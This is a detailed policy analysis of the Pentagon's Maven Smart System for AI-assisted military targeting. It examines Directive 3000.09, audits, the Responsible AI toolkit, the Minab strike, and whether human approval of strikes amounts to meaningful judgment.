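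How much the change matters depends on which actions the AI would start, and Bloomberg's excerpts do not specify them. If it turned a satellite toward a suspicious truck, a mistake would waste some satellite time. If it nominated the truck as a target, people would still have to accept or reject the nomination. If it fired a missile at the truck, a person monitoring it might have only a few seconds to notice an error and stop it. That weapon would be autonomous under Directive 3000.09, and senior officials would have to approve it twice unless an exception applied.

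The doctrine also contains warnings that are hard to reconcile with a plan to remove people. It tells the military to "exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight." An appendix on the history of automation in targeting adds that automation cannot replace human thinking or active communication, and that commanders are responsible for following the law of war and the rules of engagement whatever tool they use. The doctrine acknowledges that AI poses "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them.

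The drafters also expect AI to improve the evidence, for example by quickly comparing reports on a target from several sensors. Targeting experts who spoke to Bloomberg hoped software could check targets against public sites such as Google Maps and flag conflicts for a person to review. CENTCOM's later changes to MSS reportedly do something similar.

The Joint Staff called the revisions "significant" and said they came from a multiyear process, so the war with Iran, then in its second month, probably did not prompt the new chapter. The doctrine also has new material on reducing civilian harm, but Bloomberg could not tell whether any of it was a response to the war. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions." This is consistent with the new chapter if he meant present practice, because the chapter is about the future.

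### The 90-day deadline

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered a revision of Directive 3000.09 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required a review every year after that.

The memorandum gives few instructions about the new directive's content. The Pentagon must ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and the result must fit the administration's wider policy of removing unnecessary barriers to AI. The memorandum does not mention the standard of appropriate human judgment, and its only reference to human oversight is a complaint that America's competitors disregard it. It requires AI to be reliable and controllable, but defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action,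 which a human on the loop could provide.

Another part of the memorandum may be more relevant to MSS. It gave officials the same 90 days to issue a policy on the use of AI in national security systems. This category includes intelligence and command systems, so the policy could cover MSS whether or not it is a weapon. The president also ordered a classified annex, which could contain rules the public cannot see.

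Gallego sent his letter a week after the memorandum, worried that 90 days was too short to analyze the risks. He asked who would deal with civilian harm from decision-support software, and whether enemies might trick hastily fielded weapons into killing civilians so that host countries would expel American forces. He requested answers by 26 June. Horowitz was less concerned, and told NOTUS that the existing directive could accommodate new technology and that he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons.

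No public report through early December 2026 appears to describe a new directive. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished the revision without publishing it. The public learned of the new targeting doctrine only after nearly three months, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that the directive hasn't changed. The 2023 version remains in force unless the Pentagon has replaced it.

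### Proposals in Congress

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its own rules on 10 June in its draft of the defense policy bill for fiscal year 2027. According to Liang, the draft would require the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment" and to design and use the relevant systems so that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force." The draft would place a more direct duty on the people who use the systems than the current directive does, because the directive's central sentence covers only design.

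The draft's requirements for a system include supervision by a human operator, a way to intervene or shut it down, and records of the data and logic used to select targets. Such records could have helped CENTCOM establish whether Maven played a part in the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. The Pentagon would also have to keep a repository of failures and near misses. The near misses could be especially useful, because a count of wrong strikes leaves out the wrong targets that somebody caught in time.

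The committee supported the military's adoption of AI, endorsing autonomous weapons and urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It would rely on the Pentagon's independent testing office to enforce the new testing rules, although the administration had asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

NOTUS reports that a provision in a draft bill would apply to MSS more directly, by forbidding the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment." Staff use MSS to plan attacks, so the rule would cover it even if MSS is not a weapon. The standard would remain as vague as before, however, because the bill does not explain what the judgment must consist of. The draft would also ban using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon.

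The House Armed Services Committee's version is weaker. It tells the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues, but lets it decide most of the details. As of 17 November, Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final bill, and the bill's future was uncertain, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

If the Senate's rules fail this year, they could return soon. They largely follow a bill by Jack Reed and Chris Coons, Democratic senators whose party won both houses in November. Reed is in line to chair the Armed Services Committee when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

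## Audits and tools for applying the Pentagon's AI ethical principles

Directive 3000.09 probably does not cover MSS, but the Pentagon's AI ethical principles do, because they apply to all of its AI, in combat and elsewhere. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, developed them over 15 months, according to the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, and the secretary of defense adopted them in February 2020. The Associated Press' *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020) said the principles cover, for example, systems that scan aerial imagery for targets, which is a fair description of Maven.

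The principles are short and general. The last column of the table turns each one into a question an investigator could ask about targeting software.

| Principle | What it requires | A question about MSS |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | People use appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for the AI | Who accepted this nomination, and what evidence did that person see? |
| Equitable | The Pentagon takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias | Does the software mistake civilian vehicles for military ones more often in some places than in others? |
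| Traceable | The relevant staff understand the technology and can audit its methods and data sources | Which image, database entry and model version supported this nomination? |
| Reliable | The AI has well-defined uses, and testing within those uses continues throughout its life | Has anyone tested this model on images like the one on the screen? |
| Governable | People can detect unintended behavior and switch the system off | If a model starts to fail, who will notice, and how quickly can someone disable it? |

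The "equitable" principle has a practical meaning in targeting. Suppose farmers in one province drive the same pickup that a militia uses to carry machine guns. A model might flag 10 percent of their trucks, compared with 2 percent in a province where farmers drive a different truck. For the same number of trucks, analysts would have five times as many chances to approve an attack on a farmer in the first province.

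The question about traceability is the only one that CENTCOM has publicly answered for a real strike. It could not say whether Maven had played a part in the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. A useful record would have to show both whether Maven was used and which model version, because developers regularly revise its algorithms and the version used in a strike may be gone by the time anyone investigates. But CENTCOM's answer may not breach the traceability principle, which calls for auditable methods, data sources and documentation for the technology as a whole and does not explicitly require a record of each target nomination.

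Operators at Scarlet Dragon turned off algorithms whose accuracy had dropped, which shows that parts of Maven are governable. It is less clear whether turning off a bad model in MSS would also remove it from the other tools that NGA's Maven program supplies.

### From the 2021 memo to the toolkit

In May 2021 the deputy secretary of defense reaffirmed the principles in a memo and set out six "tenets" for applying them, an approach the Pentagon calls Responsible AI. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarizes the tenets as mainly stressing oversight across the Pentagon, verification, real-time monitoring and cooperation with allies. Alissa Czyz, who directed a GAO review of the subject, said the memo signals what the department wants done but is "not a department instruction."

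An implementation plan with 64 tasks followed in June 2022. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the October 2026 report on that review, the plan put the CDAO in charge of guidance and left the armed services and agencies to do most of the work with their own staff and money. One of the first tasks they completed was choosing people to lead the work.

The plan's main product is a toolkit that the CDAO put online in November 2023. The *Responsible AI Toolkit* (2023) describes itself as a "voluntary process" for bringing AI projects into line with the principles. A project team answers questions about its system, writes down what could go wrong in short "statements of concern," and gets a list of more than 70 tools that might help, most of them open-source. A chart of roles shows who should answer each question, so that a program manager does not have to guess at what only an engineer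 or lawyer would know.

The toolkit also includes a guide for finding sources of risk. The CDAO warns that the guide's questions are not "go/no-go criteria" and do not give anyone authority to operate a system. A team could therefore complete the assessment, find a serious problem and still field its software, unless some other rule or a superior prevented it.

In *DAGR, SHIELD, and the DoD Responsible AI Toolkit*, Johnson and Hanna (2024) argue that responsible AI gives soldiers and commanders more assurance about the technology. Johnson was the toolkit's chief architect. More trust is good if the tests behind it are relevant. But the West Point cadets relied more on an adviser described as extensively tested, even though the description included nothing about its accuracy. A completed assessment could mislead an analyst in the same way if the team had never tested the software in the conditions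 where the analyst was using it.

By September 2025 the CDAO was adding a version for rapid deployment that shows only the most essential questions, according to Johnson (2025). This could help a small team that would otherwise skip the process, though its value depends on which questions the CDAO left out.

NGA set up its own course, called GREAT, on the responsible use of AI models that analyze imagery. MeriTalk describes it as the first in the intelligence community to train both users and developers in this subject. Training both makes sense because developers can learn how analysts read confidence scores, and analysts can learn which images the developers never tested.

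The agency's pilot program for accrediting models is meant to give everyone the same standards. In GovCIO's *NGA Goes Big on Data Labeling Amid AI Development*, Vice Adm. Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, listed accuracy, precision and "locational error" among the program's subjects. Locational error can be as deadly as a wrong label, as the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade showed. Whitworth particularly emphasized "distinction," the legal term for telling military targets from civilians. An accredited model could help by separating launchers from timber trucks, but an analyst would still have to determine whether a correctly labeled truck was carrying soldiers or refugees.

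### A worked example: labeling a truck

The toolkit's assessment has six steps, which the CDAO's *RAI Toolkit Executive Summary* calls SHIELD, after their initials. The following example applies them to one function of MSS, labeling a vehicle in a satellite image. The example's concerns, limits and results are invented.

**Set Foundations.** A team with a new version of a model that finds missile launchers writes a statement of concern: "The model may label a civilian truck as a launcher, and an analyst may confirm the label." The team makes an engineer responsible for measuring the model's errors and an intelligence officer for measuring the analysts' errors.

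**Hone Operationalizations.** The team turns the concern into something it can measure. It decides that the model should mislabel no more than 2 percent of civilian trucks in desert, forest or snow, and that analysts should catch at least 90 percent of the wrong labels.

**Improve & Innovate.** The model mislabels 5 percent of the trucks in a first test. Many of the mislabeled trucks are timber trucks, so the engineers add pictures of timber trucks to the training data. They also change the display so analysts can see the date of each image.

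**Evaluate Status.** In the next test, the model mislabels 1 percent of trucks in desert, 2 percent in forest and 9 percent in snow. Analysts catch 70 percent of the errors. Among 1,000 civilian trucks in the desert, the model would mislabel ten and analysts would miss three of those errors. Among 1,000 in the snow, it would mislabel 90 and they would miss 27. The model meets the team's limit in two landscapes, but the analysts don't meet theirs in any.

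The toolkit can make the problem hard to overlook, but the officials in charge still have to decide what to do about it. They could hold the new version back, release it only for desert and forest with more time for review, or release it everywhere with a warning about snow.

For traceability, the team saves the test images, the scores, the model version and the name of the official who made the decision. MSS would also have to store the model's version number with each label. If a missile later hit a timber truck in the snow, an investigator could check whether staff had used the model in conditions where the team had found it weak.

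**Detect via continuous Monitoring.** Each month the team runs the model on a fixed set of images with known contents and checks a sample of analysts' decisions. The fixed set would reveal a faulty update, but the team would also need new pictures from the war to discover that the enemy had started to disguise launchers as timber trucks.

The example depends on the team thinking of the right concern. A statement about wrong labels would not have protected the school at Minab, where the error came from an old database entry. The statement "Users may believe that MSS checks the age of intelligence" might have helped. Some CENTCOM staff did believe this, and a team could have discovered it by asking them.

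The project team also does not control the pace of work, because the command sets the workload. Analysts who catch 70 percent of errors at 30 labels an hour might catch fewer at 300. The CDAO wrote that the toolkit began with the governance of technology and that later versions would include guidance on operations.

### The 2022 report on Maven's contracts

*Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022) is a public audit of Maven itself by the Defense Department's Inspector General. The evaluators examined four contracts and one cooperative agreement that the program and the Army awarded between September 2018 and February 2020. Three of the contracts went to ECS Federal, which managed many of the other companies working on Maven, and one went to MORSE, which tested the algorithms. Carnegie Mellon University led the academic team under the cooperative agreement.

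The evaluators concluded that officials had monitored this work according to federal contracting rules. Officials met the contractors every week, reviewed the finances and inspected the algorithms' performance after each round of testing and fielding. A contracting representative said that the chief of Project Maven, who served as technical monitor for all five awards, spent considerable time on monitoring because few people in the department understood how to develop AI.

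But the project had not written its methods down. It used provisional measures and procedures that went beyond the usual contracting rules, and the evaluators feared these would be lost as the program grew and people left. The concern was timely because the Pentagon divided Maven between NGA and the CDAO later that year. During the evaluation, the project supplied a standard operating procedure, a description of roles and an acquisition guide, and the inspector general closed the recommendation to document the methods. A second recommendation, that the Pentagon's acquisition office consider using Maven's methods elsewhere, was still open when the report came out.

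None of this shows whether Maven chose targets well. Suppose a contract requires a new model and a test report every six months. The company delivers both on time, the report shows that the model finds 60 percent of tanks, and officials discuss the result at their weekly meeting. The monitoring would pass the audit. It would take a different kind of audit to determine whether 60 percent is good enough for finding targets and what analysts do about the errors.

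The inspector general's staff compared contract documents with the rules. They interviewed people at the Army's contracting command, its research laboratory and Project Maven, all remotely because of the pandemic. They did not interview the commands that used the software. An audit of targeting would instead start with a sample of nominations, including some that officers had rejected. The auditors would check what each object was, what evidence the reviewers had opened, how long they had spent on it and whether anyone had vetted the intelligence.

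The inspector general's 2022 evaluation grew out of an evaluation of Project Maven, completed in November 2019, that sounds broader. The 2019 report is classified, so it may address questions about targeting that the public version of the 2022 report does not answer.

### GAO's reviews in 2026

In April 2026 GAO published a review of 13 AI acquisitions at four federal agencies. k4i's *Maven and USAi*, a secondhand summary, reports that GAO used NGA's Maven as one of two examples of mature purchasing. This would fit the inspector general's favorable view of the contracts, but both are judgments about how the government buys AI.

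GAO's report of 14 October dealt more directly with the ethical principles. GAO surveyed ten parts of the Defense Department, asking each about one of the 378 AI projects the department had reported by February. Most had taken at least first steps toward applying the principles. According to KJZZ, six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in operations, four said its requirements were not aligned with the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor it continuously after deployment. Czyz pointed out that some of the projects were at an early stage.

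The figure of six should not count against the projects, since a team that has found no risks in a targeting program may not have looked for any. It is more concerning that three officials did not know about monitoring, because the principle of reliability calls for testing throughout a system's life.

According to *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the website Bot Mutiny's summary of the GAO report, the Marine Corps said that responsible-AI tools were unavailable on classified networks. If so, an MSS team could not use them to assess classified data on those networks. The Air Force said that companies disclosed too little about the data or algorithms behind their proprietary models, a problem that could also arise with the commercial language models in MSS.

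Bot Mutiny also lists NGA among the ten organizations surveyed, but NGA may not have answered about Maven. Ten projects are too few to represent the department. Officials were describing their own work, and GAO did not test the software.

Neither the inspector general's 2022 report nor these accounts of GAO's work include a completed toolkit assessment of MSS. The CDAO's *Responsible AI* page links to the toolkit, the principles and the 2022 plan, but not to a finished assessment of any system. Because the process is voluntary, the MSS office may have completed an assessment and kept it internal, or never started one.

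### Staff and strategy in late 2026

The principles formally remain in place. In September 2026 the CDAO still stated on its website that it does not develop or deploy AI unless it is "aligned with DoD's AI Ethical Principles." That claim is stronger than GAO's survey supports. The four officials were answering about the 2021 tenets, so their answers do not strictly contradict it, but a voluntary toolkit gives the office no way to guarantee that alignment.

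In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the 2022 plan for applying the principles were incomplete, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials attributed the gap to other priorities, including guidance on generative AI. Four parts of the department told GAO that they had run into problems during the gap, and that more collaboration could have helped.

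The CDAO's Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was restructuring. GAO recommended that the CDAO address the shortage and give the council a charter. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that the Pentagon agreed to both. The division presumably continued when the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office a month later.

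The restructuring began in August 2025, when Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg placed the CDAO, which had reported directly to him, under the research and engineering office. The CDAO (2025) said the move would accelerate the Pentagon's adoption of AI. Andrew Mapes, the CDAO's acting deputy chief, said in May 2026 that the move was letting the office work much faster, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026).

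The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* objects that the move treats AI as a research project when the harder task is getting people to use it, and rejects the idea that the military must choose between fast adoption and responsible use. In 2025 the CDAO also eliminated its technology directorate, which had received more than $340 million in fiscal year 2024. An official told MeriTalk (*DoD CDAO to Cut CTO Directorate in FY2026 Budget*) that the cut would have "minimal mission impact" because the other directorates had their own technical staff.

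The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy kept the term "Responsible AI" but changed its emphasis. According to GAO, the strategy calls for an "AI first" force on a wartime footing and says Responsible AI should use models without supplier restrictions that might limit lawful military uses. The Pentagon demanded the same freedom in its dispute with Anthropic. Removing such restrictions does not help a model pass tests of accuracy and traceability, though a model without them might still pass every one. Owen Daniels of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times responsible AI and effective AI should be considered the same thing, since good testing shows soldiers what a system can and cannot do.

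The CDAO is supposed to ensure that the Pentagon uses AI responsibly, but it also wants MSS to spread. In June 2026 its *Leadership* page listed the MSS program director among the officials of the office, which also oversees Responsible AI. An outside tester would be a useful check on it.

The Pentagon's operational test office could do that job, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff in May 2025 as part of a wider effort to save money and streamline the department. The Washington Times (2025) reported a cut from 94 to 30 civilians. The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026) reports a cut from 126 to 30, possibly because the larger figure includes military staff or contractors, and adds that the office lost oversight of 90 programs. The Senate's draft defense bill would have the office enforce new testing rules for AI, with about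 a quarter to a third of its former staff.

On 30 July 2026 the office's director, Amy Henninger, restricted access to 25 years of its unclassified annual reports. Readers now need a military access card to open them on the department's network. The Pentagon said that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered details into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles." The risk is real for a system such as MSS, because an enemy who knew that its models failed in snow could time its operations for snowy weather. Senator Elizabeth Warren replied that hiding reports of malfunctions could lead to service members' deaths. She added that Henninger had promised at her confirmation hearing to inform the public about such problems "to the maximum extent possible."

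## Whether the officials' account of the human role meets the standard

The Pentagon has restricted its test reports and has not released its inquiry into the Minab strike, so most public information about what people do when they choose targets with MSS comes from officials' statements. Officials say that a person approves every strike, that the software only recommends, and that faster software gives people more time to think.

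### Three official claims

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command (CENTCOM), made the first claim most plainly. In a video on 11 March 2026, he said humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot," according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. On 16 April he told reporters that "humans are always in the loop in this process," according to The Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*. Schuyler Moore, then CENTCOM's chief technology officer, had said in 2024 that a person checked every step involving AI. In June 2026 a Pentagon official made a narrower promise to keep a human in the loop for "critical operational decisions," the scope of which depends on which decisions someone judges to be critical.

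No public evidence contradicts the claim that people approved the strikes in Iran, but people also approved the strike on the school in Minab. According to The New Indian Express, intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers and commanders all helped review the site.

Vice Adm. Frank Whitworth, then director of NGA, made the second claim in late 2024. Asked about accountability, he said it stays with the commander and called MSS an aid to decisions, adding, "It is not a decision-maker." The transcript is in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Transforming Terrain*. Palantir also says that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets. In May 2026 Melissa Johnson, the top acquisition official at Special Operations Command, said AI was there to enhance an operator's judgment and "not to replace" it, according to WTOP News' *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield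 AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026). In June a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets," NDTV reported.

Brig. Gen. John Cogbill of the XVIII Airborne Corps described a smaller role for people, who would override the AI when it strays. But even if an officer examines every recommendation, the software influences what he considers. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on MSS to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Suppose MSS ranks 1,000 possible targets and a commander has time to consider 50. He makes all 50 decisions, but the ranking largely determines which 950 targets he does not consider that day.

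The third claim is well supported in principle but has the least published data behind it. If, as Drew Cukor said, analysts spent 97 percent of their time gathering data, software could save them a great deal of work without cutting into their time to think. Lt. Gen. Michael Conley, who heads Air Force Special Operations Command, gave a good example from the Iran war, where his troops used AI to turn top-secret intelligence into a version they could share at a lower classification. According to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, intelligence then reached a cockpit in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes. A pilot who learns of a missile threat that much sooner has more time to decide what to do.

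But officials also describe the saved time as a way to strike sooner. A Pentagon official told the Associated Press that the aim was to help troops identify targets more quickly and so speed up strikes, WTOP News reported. The April 2026 targeting doctrine likewise says AI is expected to "increase the tempo of operations," according to NDTV. If a command uses the saved time to strike sooner, it can't also use that time to recheck the evidence.

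CENTCOM's spokesman, Captain Timothy Hawkins, told Bloomberg that AI helps soldiers make "smarter decisions faster," according to NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours*. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, spoke in September of making "better decisions faster with data," according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*. Officials have published many figures on speed but none that would show whether the decisions were better, such as the share of strikes that hit the wrong target.

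### Two readings of the standard

Directive 3000.09 requires weapon designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment." MSS is probably not a weapon under the directive, but officials cite the standard when they answer questions about AI in targeting, so it is fair to compare their account with it.

On a formal reading, MSS meets the standard if an authorized person can refuse each strike. The directive's central sentence requires a weapon to "allow" human judgment, and an officer who can refuse a strike has the opportunity to exercise it, even if he does not. The directive also sets no minimum time for a decision, and it permits weapons that choose their own targets after a person has activated them. It would be odd to accept one human decision before such a weapon makes several attacks but object to a system in which an officer approves each attack.

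That last argument is weaker than it looks. Senior officials review most autonomous weapons twice, but they do not have to review MSS if it is not a weapon. The judgment of the officer who approves a strike then matters more, because he may be the main safeguard.

A substantive reading takes "judgment" to mean more than approval, so the officer also needs adequate information, enough time, an understanding of the system's limits and a real chance to refuse. The United States read the word this way in its 2018 paper for the UN talks, with its example of the operator who approves strikes by reflex. The phrase "appropriate levels" supports this reading too, since it implies that a person can exercise more or less judgment. The directive's requirements for training and clear controls would also make little sense if uninformed approval were enough.

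Two other texts support the substantive reading and apply to MSS even if it is not a weapon. The Pentagon's AI ethical principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care," and the April 2026 doctrine warns against relying too heavily on AI output.

The substantive reading fits the texts better, but it is harder to apply because none of the documents specifies how many seconds or images are enough. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of Special Operations Command, can imagine AI determining which targets to hit, but only if people are confident that it will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered." This alternative test would rely more on evidence of the system's reliability than on a person approving each strike, and the Pentagon has published little such evidence for MSS.

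### Information

An officer who approves a strike through MSS can probably draw on more evidence than one could in 2003, since a single map combines data from more than 150 sources. Whitworth said that Maven also shows that officer a confidence level for an identification. This helps only if high-confidence identifications are usually correct, and those of the Air Force's experimental program in 2021 were not.

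An officer with more sources may still not see the relevant one. The analyst's 2019 note about the building at Minab never reached the commanders. *Провал розвідки і технологій*, from the Ukrainian news site Focus.ua, reports that one Pentagon official who took part in the inquiry said the staff had been confident in their intelligence and had learned from Minab never to be too confident.

Nobody outside the military knows what the approving officer usually sees. If he sees the image, its date and the sources that disagree, he can judge the target himself. If he sees only a target number, a recommended weapon and the word "validated," he has to trust the people who worked on the file before him, and they may have relied on the same database entry.

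### Time

A cell of 20 people that met the Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour would have an average of 72 seconds of one person's time for each decision. CENTCOM has not published how long its staff spent on any target in Iran, so it is impossible to say how close they came to that pace.

A few seconds can be enough for a good decision. In 2004, Army squad leader Nick Ellison was on patrol in Kirkuk, Iraq, when he met two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold their fire. The men were firing to celebrate their brother's wedding. A congressional human rights commission opened a hearing on military AI with this story on 16 September 2026, according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

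Ellison had very little time but excellent information. An officer looking at the same car from above would see two armed men and muzzle flashes, and a model that labeled the gun would be right. The officer would need longer than Ellison did, perhaps long enough to find the wedding party down the road.

Craig Jones, who studies the kill chain, believes that MSS has made decisions "much quicker in some ways than the speed of thought," according to Vision of Humanity's *how ai is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*. This is no cause for concern if he means ranking weapons or searching an image, but if he also means human approval, that approval can't count as "judgment" in any sense that requires thought. Cooper's statement is similarly ambiguous. He said in the same video that AI can turn "processes" lasting hours or days into seconds, but he didn't say whether any human review was among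 them.

### Understanding the system's limits

The clearest evidence against the officials' account is that, before the Minab strike, some CENTCOM staff wrongly expected MSS to warn them about stale intelligence.

NGA has tried to teach people about the technology. Whitworth said that everyone who works on Maven's code takes the agency's GREAT course, which covers the legal principles of humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction, and ends with a pledge to follow them. In late 2024 the agency was still arranging to offer the course to military commands. An analyst could take this pledge sincerely and still be unaware that MSS did not check how old a database entry was.

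The agency's pilot program for accrediting models could fill part of the gap. As Whitworth described it, evaluators at the first level look at a model's documentation and the certification of the people behind it. At the second level they look more closely at the training data, and at the third they compare what the model produces with what went into it. He did not expect any model to reach the fourth level for a while. Users would need to know what each level means, because a model could pass the first on its paperwork before anyone at NGA had closely examined its answers.

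Training also has limits. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the September hearing that a small change in the input to a statistical model can substantially change its output. An analyst can learn that a model does badly in snow, but would find it much harder to predict that it will fail on a particular photograph of a road. Lt. Col. Patricia Brennan of the Air Force, writing for The Washington Institute, argues that analysts must still know when to question a machine's recommendation. The Pentagon has not published how many of MSS's more than 100,000 users have had training that would help them do this.

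### A real chance to refuse

Military staff do sometimes refuse to rely on the software. Operators at Scarlet Dragon switched off algorithms that had become less accurate, and Israeli personnel in an experiment were more reluctant to approve strikes when a machine recommended them than when human officers did. But the Army targeter whom Katrina Manson described was skeptical at first and later clicked "accept, accept, accept."

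Rank and pressure also affect whether a person can refuse. CNN's sources said that senior commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence. A junior analyst who knows that his commander has already set such a warning aside may not think it worth raising again. The Decoder cites a Wall Street Journal report that human review of lethal decisions was underfunded, which would leave fewer people with the time to object.

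Even if CENTCOM published the number of nominations its officers rejected in Iran, the figure would be hard to interpret. A cell that rejects almost nothing might be careless, or others might already have removed the bad targets before the nominations reached it. CENTCOM could learn more by planting a few wrong nominations in an exercise and seeing what happens to the person who stops them.

### Prepared and dynamic targets

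Approvals that take the same amount of time can involve very different amounts of judgment. An officer who takes 30 seconds to approve an attack on a missile depot may be relying on a file that took other people three weeks to prepare. If he has 30 seconds to approve an attack on a launcher that software has just found on a road, he can rely only on the rules his commander wrote in advance.

| Condition | Prepared target | Dynamic target |
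|---|---|---|
| Information | Staff can wait for a new image or look for a second source | The officer has live video and whatever is already on the map |
| Time | Days or weeks, unless every target needs its last check at once | Minutes or less, because the target may move or fire |
| Understanding of limits | Staff can ask how old a record is and which checks MSS has made | The officer has to know this before the target appears |
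| Chance to refuse | The attack can usually wait for another day | Refusing may let a launcher escape or fire |

Moving targets remain hard whatever software people use. Whitworth ran CENTCOM's work on relocatable targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq and called it one of the hardest things he had ever done. "Mobiles are still that hard," he said two decades later. A fast approval is much easier to defend when the evidence is plain, such as when a launcher has just fired from an empty field, than when the target is a parked car in a city.

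Minab shows that the review of a prepared target can also fail the test. The school could not move, and the site had been in the database for years, but its final review was as rushed as a moving target's would be.

The officials' account meets the formal reading of the standard, as far as anyone outside the military can tell. It does not meet the substantive reading, because officials say who makes the decision but leave out most of what that person knows and has time to check. MSS may well meet the substantive standard for many targets, but at Minab the information was wrong, and some CENTCOM staff misunderstood the software.

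### Defenders, critics and the errors of manual targeting

Defenders of MSS can point out that people made terrible targeting errors without it. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) cites a 2015 US strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people and the 2021 Kabul drone strike. The Chinese embassy bombing and the 50 failed strikes on Iraqi leaders are further examples. Former military officials made a similar defense after Minab when they told Semafor that humans were to blame.

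This history is a good reason not to assume that slow, manual work is safe. It does not support the claim that human approval is a sufficient safeguard, because people approved all of those strikes. The reviewers of the embassy target had plenty of time, but their information was so poor that they would have failed the substantive test even though no AI was involved.

Critics reply that a faster system multiplies whatever errors remain. Suppose a staff without the software approves 100 targets a week and 4 percent are wrong, resulting in four wrong strikes. If the staff approves 1,000 a week with the software and 2 percent are wrong, the error rate has halved but the number of wrong strikes has risen to 20. To keep the number at four, the error rate would have to fall to 0.4 percent.

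A defender could answer that the military would have struck the same 1,000 targets over ten weeks. In that case the slower method produces 40 wrong strikes and the faster one produces 20. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether faster targeting adds targets or only strikes the same ones sooner. The Iran campaign does not settle this, because the United States had also chosen a much larger war than the one it fought in Yemen a year earlier.

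Speed has another disadvantage, even if the target list stays the same. If staff discover after 100 strikes that one database is out of date, they can still recheck the other 900 targets, but they can't do that if they strike all 1,000 on the first day.

The software could also make each decision more accurate, but the first evidence from combat is not encouraging. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for Airwars and The Intercept, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that early military AI reduced civilian harm in Somalia, and reports that harm increased when the technology was introduced. The timing does not show that the software caused the increase, since commanders may have ordered more strikes or loosened their rules. The models have also improved since then. But defenders who expect AI to protect civilians would need to show a case where it has.

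Emelia Probasco makes a more careful defense in *Beyond Targeting*, written with Igor Mikolic-Torreira. They argue that software like MSS could speed up ammunition supply and the planning of air missions "while maintaining quality and human judgement," in the words of CSET's summary. They acknowledge that such software brings new risks while removing old ones, and want commands to have their own teams to evaluate it. Their case would be stronger if the XVIII Airborne Corps, their model for this approach, had published its error rates along with its times and staff numbers.

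Military lawyers mainly ask what an officer could feasibly have checked at the time, which may be very little if an attack is imminent. Commanders can also settle much of the legal question in advance by writing criteria for a class of target, as they did in 2003. These points are a sound defense of many dynamic strikes, but a weaker one when the attacker chooses the deadline, as the United States did on the first day in Iran.

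Retired Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, who once led Project Maven, holds commanders responsible for verifying their intelligence and sees no excuse for failing to do so. He does not object in principle to AI in war, and once predicted that it would play a central role in any conflict with China. His view is hard to reconcile with the formal reading, because he would still fault a commander who could refuse a target but had not verified it.

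The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, has long argued that people must make the legal judgments behind an attack. American officials would agree, but they and their critics disagree about what making such a judgment requires. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the September hearing that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She said that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation. She wants tests under realistic time pressure that also check whether operators can interrupt the system.

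Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the same hearing that AI was not the source of every problem. It can help verify intelligence and detect changes in imagery, and it works within limits that people set. If commanders allow an attack to kill up to ten civilians, better software will not lower that limit. An officer with good information and ample time could still approve a strike that a stricter commander would forbid.

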